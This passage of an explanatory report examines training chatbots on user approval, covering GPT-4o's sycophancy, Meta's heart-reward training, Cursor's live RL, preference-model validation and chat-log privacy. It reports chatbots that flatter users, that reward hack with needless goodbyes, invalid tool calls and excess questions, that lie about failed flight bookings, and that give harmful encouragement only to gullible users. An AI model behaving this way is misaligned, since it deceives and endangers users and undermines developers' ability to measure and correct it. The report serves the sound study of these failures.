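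The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and says each change may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI's first remedy was a new system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company examined the update and blamed the weight it had given to exchanges that users liked.

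### Why the A/B tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI gave several candidate versions to small groups of users. The version it later released, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back each day.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them, whether it gets them with better answers or with flattery. Neither the training nor the test separated the two, so the test couldn't provide an independent check. OpenAI's other tests, run without live users, also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.

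Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

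### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but it didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

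Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from March, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI was reluctant to go back further because it would lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Training on users' choices may also have shaped GPT-4o well before April. According to passages that ziyunli quotes from the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), GPT-4o learned from comparisons in which users picked one of two responses. ChatGPT showed these comparisons millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on users' choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing the choices could make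 the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because the model was popular.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That winter, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called for "better use of user signals".

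OpenAI has also let users choose a style. By February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o, only about 0.1% of users still chose that model each day, but some of them pleaded with Altman to keep it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took such users' preferences into account in later models, which have settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings at least limit the extra warmth to people who ask for it, whereas the April update changed the default for everyone.

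Developers can also use user feedback to choose test cases instead of to reward a model. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Flattery does little to improve a model's score on such a test if the claims are judged by something other than users' approval. But if the flagged conversations came from the older model, they were selected for its mistakes, so almost any new model would look better on them.

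### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has published the most detailed account of training a chatbot on approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can add to Meta AI's responses by pressing and holding them. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often were more likely to return to the app. When the share of responses that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, and people who enjoy the app may simply be more likely both to react to responses and to return.

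Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, so Han and colleagues upsampled responses with hearts to make up 10% of a million training examples. They trained a classifier on these examples, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to predict whether a response would get a heart.

The classifier's scores are therefore much higher than the real chances of a heart. Upsampling raised the odds of a heart by a factor of 111, from 1:999 to 1:9. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1:1 in the training data, so the odds in ordinary use are 1:111, which is a probability of 1/112, or about 0.9%.

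| Score | Chance of a heart in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |

The correction doesn't change which of two responses ranks higher, so the classifier is still useful for choosing between them. But anyone who reads a score of 0.5 as an even chance will overestimate the true probability by a factor of 56.

Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using this score and two other rewards learned from annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts. In all three versions of the model, the weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Meta then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version.

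| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is clearly more than chance, but it amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million responses. The 9.7% rise is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

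According to the paper's introduction, hearts rose while the model maintained helpfulness and safety, but the table shows losses in both. Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

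Most of the visible change was in tone. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of its responses hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

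### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The aggressive version also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user kept typing gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye every time. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The classifier learned this pattern, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

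Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes from the moderate version and classed it as free of visible reward hacking. But its use of "bye" almost tripled, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The moderate version may have been reward hacking in a milder way that is harder to notice in any one conversation.

The goodbyes can explain little of the increase in hearts. If a response with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such responses from 0.72% to 2.8% would add about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Some users may have liked the warmth, but hearts don't measure whether users got better help.

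Chai's reward model favoured responses that kept people talking, while Meta's favoured ones that ended the conversation. Each company's chatbot learned whatever behaviour tended to accompany the chosen signal. To limit this, Han and colleagues tried several weights on the heart reward and judged the moderate one a good balance. They also suggest, but have not tested, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This would still reward a goodbye to someone who is leaving, but probably not one in reply to gibberish.

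### Cursor's live training

Programmers can often judge a chatbot's work by running it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor used live coding sessions in 2026 to train Composer, the model behind its code editor's agent. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits to users' code. To test the result, Cursor measured how often those edits stayed in the code and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.

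Each training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs coding tests on the new version and releases it if no results are significantly worse. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version being trained, which avoids most of the problems with off-policy data.

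In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Cursor gives no margins of error. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the improvement in users' reactions. When Chai delayed its chatbot's responses by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

Composer's training led to two reward hacks. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these examples earned no reward and no penalty. Suppose a hard task earns +1 if Composer succeeds and −1 if it fails, and it succeeds 30% of the time. Trying earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Training therefore made Composer produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as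 failures.

The other hack was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function. Cursor doesn't say what it changed.

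Both hacks created a new kind of selection bias, because the model learned behaviors in training that kept its likely failures out of the data.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacks easier to catch, because real users have work to finish and will object. This is more plausible for code than for conversation, because a program that doesn't run is hard to mistake for a success. But an edit with a security flaw can stay in the code unnoticed for months, and Cursor discovered the excess of questions through monitoring rather than users' complaints.

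### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far such training can go. They used simulated users because it would be unethical to let a chatbot learn to manipulate real people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the simulated ratings with KTO over several rounds.

In one setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. The original model had almost always responded safely, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage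 the users.

Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a mixed population. Most simulated users rated responsible advice higher, and as few as 2% rated harmful encouragement higher. The trained chatbot gave that minority harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice.

Suppose 98% of users approve only of responsible advice and the other 2% approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone responsible advice would win 98% approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement would win 2%. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart can reach 100% by giving each the answer it favours. A company that looked only at the average would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and might take this for a small improvement.

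The chatbot could tell the groups apart because each conversation included background about the user. The descriptions of the manipulable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In a deployed system, personas and memory could provide similar clues. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

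Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. They then had GPT-4o mini remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot switched to another form of deception, which the filter was worse at detecting. Instead of lying about the booking, it tried to talk users out of it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

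Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harm. When 2% of users were manipulable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original because the benchmarks didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful answers. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores, but most of the harm remained, so a developer could easily have concluded that the added data had worked.

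These experiments show what training can produce when some users reward harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how often real users do so. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Their best argument for taking the result seriously is that training produced the harmful behaviour even when so few users were exploitable.

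### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Anthropic used an automated system to look for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with its chatbot, Claude (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed there was a plot against them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages in full, including the emojis, and told them what time to send them.

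Severe cases were rare. The most common type, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

Ratings differed when a conversation showed signs of actual harm. Users who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", gave fewer thumbs-ups than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-ups than average, and most expressed no regret. Users can't mark a response down for misleading them unless they find out that it did.

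These results don't show that users liked the harmful element. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful response. People who confide in a chatbot about a break-up may be grateful for any sympathetic reply. But if they had noticed the harmful element and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's own preference model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, had the same tendency. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to pick the best one. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the model neither favored such answers, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

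### Impulses and considered wishes

The simplest defence of training on approval assumes that people know what they want and show it by what they do, an idea economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this assumption can fail even when a company cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

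In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's wishes count as what the person really wants. The user consumes a series of items, such as videos or, in a chatbot, exchanges. After each item, the impulsive self carries on without thinking with probability p. The considered self remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, each item is worth v on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing to it. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. The expected length of a session, T, and its expected benefit to the considered self, S, are

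T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the considered self is interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps the user there. If S would be negative, the considered self stays away and both values are zero. The table gives examples with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Chatbot | p | q | Exchanges (T) | Benefit (S) |
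|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to leave | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to leave | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third chatbots would score equally in an A/B test of conversation length, though one is seven times as good for the user. If the company kept making the third chatbot harder to leave, conversations would keep getting longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that engagement is always bad. A guest who finishes the salad may well want more of it, but both bowls are empty, so the host can't tell which one the guest would want refilled.

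The model helps to explain Chai's results. In the model, a user's considered self decides whether to come back, so retention should be a better measure of benefit than conversation length. But it is a crude measure, because users keep returning as long as the benefit is above zero. Retention also did not reveal the problem at OpenAI, where test users came back more often to the sycophantic version.

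Kleinberg and colleagues built their model with social media in mind, and it fits chatbots less well. A video can start by itself, but a chatbot's user has to write the next message, which gives the considered self more chances to stop. They also assume that people can accurately estimate how much they benefit. If a chatbot has convinced someone that their restaurant will succeed, both selves approve of the advice, so there is no conflict between them. The false beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found seem to be like this.

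Dismissing users' approval too readily is also risky. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o had used it for months and gave their reasons in public, so their preference seems more considered than impulsive. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have a lasting desire to defer to a chatbot. A company needs better evidence than its own opinion of what users want before it overrules them.

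Developers could get such evidence by asking users for a second rating later. A person who gave a thumbs-up to a message for their ex-partner may feel differently a week after sending it, and developers could train on the second rating instead of the first. This would help when users approve something on impulse or come to regret it, but not when they still hold a false belief a week later. Developers can detect such a belief only by checking the chatbot's claims against the facts.

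## How can a learned preference model be validated?

A preference model can fail in several ways, and each needs its own test. It may poorly predict the user reactions in its own logs. It may predict those well but do poorly on a new chatbot that gives different answers. Or it may predict reactions to any chatbot well but still mislead its developer, because the reactions have little to do with what users need. For example, a model could always correctly predict that users will copy a short chili recipe, even if the recipe leaves out the boiling step. Similarly, OpenAI's A/B tests correctly showed that users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, but didn't reveal that it was bad for some of them.

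### Does the model predict recorded reactions?

The usual test is to keep part of the log out of training and compare the model's predictions for it with what users did. If the developer splits the log at random, the same people appear in both parts, and the model can score well by recognising them. Suppose one user gives a heart to every fifth response and starts every message with "hey bot". The model learns that "hey bot" predicts hearts, which helps it predict only this user's reactions. Keeping each user's whole history on one side of the split prevents this. It also keeps near-identical prompts sent by a script together, provided they all come from one account or address.

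Splitting by date matters too, because chatbots and habits change. Han and colleagues tested Meta's heart classifier on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. It reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it scored a randomly chosen response with a heart above a randomly chosen one without.

Those two responses usually come from different conversations, though, while training needs a model that can rank answers to the same message. Suppose 10% of responses are in companionship chats, and users heart 0.55% of those responses and 0.05% of the rest. A classifier that recognised companionship chats, but could not tell a good reply from a bad one, would still have an AUROC of about 0.73.

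Han and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's annotated comparisons. They kept one response at random from each pair and trained a reward model to predict whether annotators had preferred it. The model's accuracy at picking the preferred of two responses to the same prompt was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging, but each prompt in that dataset was equally likely to appear with the preferred or the rejected response, so the prompt alone didn't help predict the label. In Meta's logs, the chance of a heart depends heavily on the kind of conversation.

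A developer needs to check both that a model is calibrated and that it can tell better answers from worse ones. A model that gave every response a 0.1% chance of a heart would be perfectly calibrated on Meta's logs but useless for choosing between answers. It also helps to check calibration separately for recipes, code and casual conversation, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall figure.

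A trained model should also beat a simple rule. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, one of the benchmarks on which Peng and colleagues tested WildReward. PPE includes 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users. A rule based only on length agreed with 59.8% of the votes. The best reward model agreed with 66.6%, and five of the 13 reward models did worse than the length rule. When users had voted for the shorter answer, the length rule agreed with only 6.1% of the votes, and the reward models agreed with 39% to 63%. Developers should look at those votes separately to see whether a model has learned more than "longer is better". Meta's heart classifier seems to rely little on length, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with it.

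### Does it predict reactions to a new chatbot?

A chatbot trained on a preference model will write answers that are rare or absent in the old logs. Han and colleagues tested the heart classifier on ten past versions of Meta's chatbot. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts. The classifier's average scores for the versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in Meta's A/B tests.

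Ten points give only a rough estimate of a correlation. The standard method converts r to z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.95 and n = 10, z is 1.83 and the standard error is 0.38, which gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about 0.80 to 0.99. Even a correlation of 0.80 would be useful. But the calculation treats the versions as independent, and successive versions of one chatbot are probably similar in many ways.

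More importantly, Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts. Training a chatbot against a classifier pushes it toward answers that the classifier overrates. The two later versions that Meta did train to earn hearts provide a small test of this.

| | Rise in average predicted score | Rise in hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate version | 18% | 9.7% |
| Aggressive version | 33% | 28% |

Both predictions were too high, but within the A/B test's margins of error. The comparison is rough, because the classifier's scores are not actual heart rates. Still, its predictions of hearts don't seem to have been far off, even for a chatbot that said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. That chatbot had become less helpful, and predicting hearts more accurately would not have revealed this.

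A high correlation across many versions can also hide errors in ranking similar ones. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied this with 25 customer-service agents, chatbots that can look up and change a customer's orders or flights. An LLM judge scored their conversations with simulated customers, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the agents' actual success rates. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one in only 0.9% of pairs. When the rates were closer, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). This matters because a company deciding whether to release an update is usually comparing two similar versions. Averaging four judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

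### How large does an A/B test have to be?

For close comparisons, the company needs live users, and for rare reactions it needs a great many. If the heart rate is p₁ for the old version and p₂ for the new one, the number of responses needed from each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 0.10% to 0.11%, n is about 1.6 million. With a million responses in each group, the chance of detecting that rise is about 59%.

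The formula also treats responses from the same user as independent. If each user contributes m responses and the user's reactions to them have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many responses. With ten responses per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the required number rises from 1.6 million to about 2.4 million.

Meta's test had at least a million responses for each version. With exactly a million, the moderate version's 9.7% gain in hearts would lose statistical significance at the 5% level if clustering raised the variance by more than about 17%. With ten responses per user, a within-user correlation of 0.02 would raise it that much.

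Tests that measure more common reactions can be much smaller. If 17% of follow-up messages are complaints, the rate that Peng and colleagues found in WildChat, a developer could detect a drop of one tenth, to 15.3%, with about 7,300 follow-up messages for each version of the chatbot. But a language model has to label those messages, and if it mistakes new questions for complaints, a chatbot that prompts more questions will look worse than it is.

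### Do the reactions track what users need?

Bodhwani and colleagues directly compared satisfaction with task success. Three outside raters read 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers, without knowing the outcomes, and rated each from 1 to 7. The researchers determined whether the agent had completed the task mostly through automatic checks, such as whether the order in the database had changed correctly.

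The panel rated 40 conversations at 5 or higher, and the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). The agents failed in 57.3% of all 150 conversations, so a high rating was almost no evidence of success. If the overall failure rate had been 90%, the same 57.5% would have meant that satisfaction was quite informative.

The estimate of "almost nothing" comes from only 40 conversations, and the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 42% to 71%. The sample also included deliberately impaired agents. One had to stop after six steps, usually before it could change anything. It completed none of its tasks, yet its average rating was 4.6, higher than those of seven of the eight working versions, presumably because it was helpful and polite until it was cut off. A customer waiting for a refund would have noticed the failure, so these results are stronger evidence about outsiders who read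 transcripts than about users. But chatbot users also often react before they know the outcome, for example by copying a recipe before cooking it.

Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar problem in tutoring conversations that people had rated themselves. Twelve of the 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10 (39%) ended with a wrong answer. They compared this rate with a target of 20% rather than with the rate for all the tutoring conversations, so the result doesn't show whether the ratings carried any information about correctness.

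Giving the judge better evidence helped. One judge was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and was told to put task completion first. Of the conversations it scored well, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of the larger set of conversations with all 25 agents. A judge that was given only the conversation, and rated how it would have felt to the customer, did little better than chance at telling successes from failures.

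Developers often validate an LLM judge by checking that it agrees with people. In this study, two LLM judges' satisfaction scores correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and 0.83, about as high as the raters' agreement with each other. That would have reassured a developer, but the judges had only learned to share the panel's blind spot. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) reports a related result for chatbots that helped simulated customers book hotels and restaurants. LLM judges predicted that customers would prefer a chatbot that adapted to their personality (60% to 35%), although it made more unsupported claims. Outside annotators, who weren't the customers either, agreed with the judges more often than with each other.

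LLM judges can do much worse when the users are real. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, 21 computer science researchers each spent 90 minutes with a tool that inferred a profile from papers they had chosen, suggested ways to tailor a report, and then wrote it. They judged the profiles, suggestions and reports 1,044 times and were satisfied in 73% of cases. Most of the remaining judgements concerned nine common types of fault, such as profiles that overstated the user's expertise or suggestions that would have narrowed the report too much. The tool's developers had already run more than ten automatic measures on synthetic users without detecting any of the nine types.

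The four LLM judges predicted these users' dislikes no better than always answering "liked" would have, though they had the same definition of each fault and six examples that the users had. Always answering "liked" was right two-thirds of the time, because the test included two outputs the same user had liked for every one they had disliked. The test was deliberately hard, since one of the two liked outputs was the closest in style to the disliked one, and a model trained on many such ratings might do better. But some of the users' reasons weren't in the text. For example, a few users rejected suggestions because they doubted that the tool could carry them out.

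Evaluations of the same tool show how misleading a synthetic test can be. An LLM judge given a synthetic user's papers chose tailored suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. In a pilot study, five real users liked the two kinds about equally. Five people are too few to settle whether users prefer tailored suggestions, but the judge's result alone would have suggested that they clearly do.

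### What do reward-model benchmarks measure?

Benchmarks of paired responses, such as RewardBench with its 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. But they usually don't include information about the user, and they don't show what a chatbot would learn from the preference model's scores.

Frick and colleagues tested that second part by training a separate copy of the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models. They had the chatbot write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, used each reward model's scores to form preference pairs, and trained a copy on those pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes between the trained copies and a few chatbots without this training. The best copy would beat the original chatbot about 55% of the time, and four of the nine were no better than the original.

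Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with these results. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and differences among top scorers may mean little, so the correlation doesn't show that a lower score is better. It does make WildReward's weak result there less worrying. The best measures on PPE had a correlation of 0.77 with the votes. With nine reward models, the 95% interval is about 0.22 to 0.95, and 0.77 is probably an overestimate, since Frick and colleagues compared many measures. Chatbot Arena's visitors supplied both the benchmark's preferences and the final votes, so any shared taste for a certain style would also raise the correlation.

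Accuracy can be a poor guide because it counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that some mistakes hardly affect training and others even help. In the simplest version of their analysis, the pressure to write an answer more often is its current probability multiplied by the gap between its reward and the chatbot's average reward. Suppose the chatbot gives one of three chili recipes:

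| Recipe | Probability | True reward | Pressure | Pressure if the model wrongly gives the mediocre recipe 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 39% | 0 | −0.121 | −0.004 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 0.5 | +0.114 | −0.006 |
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | +0.007 | +0.010 |

With the true rewards, training pushes up the mediocre recipe's probability about 17 times as hard as the excellent one's, and the chatbot may keep writing the mediocre recipe for a long time. The reward model that can't tell mediocre from poor is less accurate, but training on its scores raises only the excellent recipe's probability. A wrong score also does little harm if the chatbot almost never writes the answer. Shang and colleagues built measures that account for these effects, and these usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The meaning of a benchmark score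 therefore depends on which chatbot the reward model will train.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* to test whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person. For 2,830 questions, each from a different person, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met that person's known requirements and one that deliberately avoided them. No reward model chose the right answer more than 76% of the time in any subject area. However, the main test gave the models no information about the person, so these scores measure how well they could choose without it. The answers that met the requirements were also better in general, which helped the models choose them. Annotators rated the answers that avoided the requirements about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Adding the person's past questions to the prompt made the models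 less accurate, but first turning those questions into a short list of likely requirements usually helped.

Ma and colleagues provide only thin evidence for their claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts training results. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained chatbot was 0.37, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

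Benchmark scores are also poor indicators of some social biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared 24 models' RewardBench scores with their behaviour on other tests. Higher-scoring models were better at preferring safe and moral answers (a correlation of 0.80) and more often avoided stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but there was no such relationship for stereotypes about gender or occupation. An overall bias score can also hide biases within individual categories. Skywork-8B, a leading model, chose the stereotyped sentence about half the time overall, which looks neutral, but did so in about 64% of the gender cases and 40% of the religion cases.

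### Validating the chili model

Suppose a developer has trained a preference model on cooking conversations and plans to use it to train a chatbot. The steps below start with the one that takes the least work, and the first three need only the existing log.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Test the model on users and months that it never saw in training | It recognises particular people or relies on outdated habits |
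| Compare it with length alone and with the type of request alone | It has learned only that short recipes, or recipes in general, get good reactions |
| Check its calibration separately for recipes, menus and casual chat | It is overconfident about one kind of answer |
| Write down the predicted change in reactions, then run an A/B test of the trained chatbot | Its predictions fail on new answers, or the chatbot has learned to exploit it |
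| Have cooks check a random sample of recipes from both versions, without knowing which is which | Users approve of recipes with faults they can't see, such as a missing boiling step |
| Ask randomly chosen users for a rating a week later | Users liked the recipe when they read it but not when they cooked it |

The developer should write down the prediction before the A/B test, because afterwards it's easy to find some measure that went up. If the developer then trains the chatbot on the preference model again, they have to repeat the test, since each round of training can teach the chatbot to give more answers that the preference model overrates.

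Delayed ratings need fewer people than hearts do. To detect a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 75%, the developer would need about 1,100 ratings for each version, provided that most people who are asked reply. The developer still needs the cooks, because a user who got ill from the beans may have stopped using the chatbot and never see the question, and a user who always boils beans anyway will give the faulty recipe a good rating.

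## What can chat logs, and models trained on them, reveal about users?

A developer who wants users to rate a conversation again after a week has to keep it for at least that long. Most methods of preference modelling also create new copies of what users wrote, and each copy can expose the person who wrote it. A language model turns the log into labels and personas, training leaves traces of the log in a chatbot's parameters, and researchers sometimes publish the log.

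People may read the log too, as Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* warned users in November 2026. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep conversations for different lengths of time, and may keep flagged ones longer. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC that outsiders don't know what data the companies remove before training.

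### How much people disclose

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) looked for personal details in 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, each from a different hashed IP address. WildChat's makers had already removed names and identifiers with Presidio, a rule-based tool from Microsoft. A second detector still found personal details in over 70% of the conversations. Presidio often misses details that aren't in a standard format.

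The 70% figure overstates the danger. Most of the detected items were names of people and organisations, and many came from stories, where it is hard to tell fictional characters from real people. The detector also mistook bits of code for web addresses. None of the bank account numbers it reported were real, but most were access tokens for online services, which can be just as damaging to leak. The detector was more reliable on the rarer categories. Nearly all the email and street addresses were correct, many belonged to real people, and one user had typed in a passport number.

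Users reveal many personal details in text they paste without editing. The detector found personal information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Some of this information is about people who never used the chatbot, such as the student in a professor's draft recommendation letter or the other party in a price negotiation.

Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive subject that such detectors don't look for, like drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing, and the detector found nothing to remove. GPT-4 labeled the subjects, and a hand check found 87% of its labels correct. That check covered only conversations GPT-4 had marked as sensitive, so it doesn't show how many GPT-4 missed. The rates may also be higher than elsewhere because WildChat's site was anonymous.

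### Identifying someone without a name

A few ordinary facts can identify one person. Suppose a user's messages reveal that they live in a town of 100,000 people, teach at a secondary school, have twins and grew up in Poland. If one resident in 100 is a teacher, one in 50 has twins and one in 40 grew up in Poland, the expected number of residents who fit all three is 0.5, so anyone who finds a match has probably found the user. This calculation treats the facts as unrelated, which is seldom quite true, but a fourth or fifth fact usually offsets the error.

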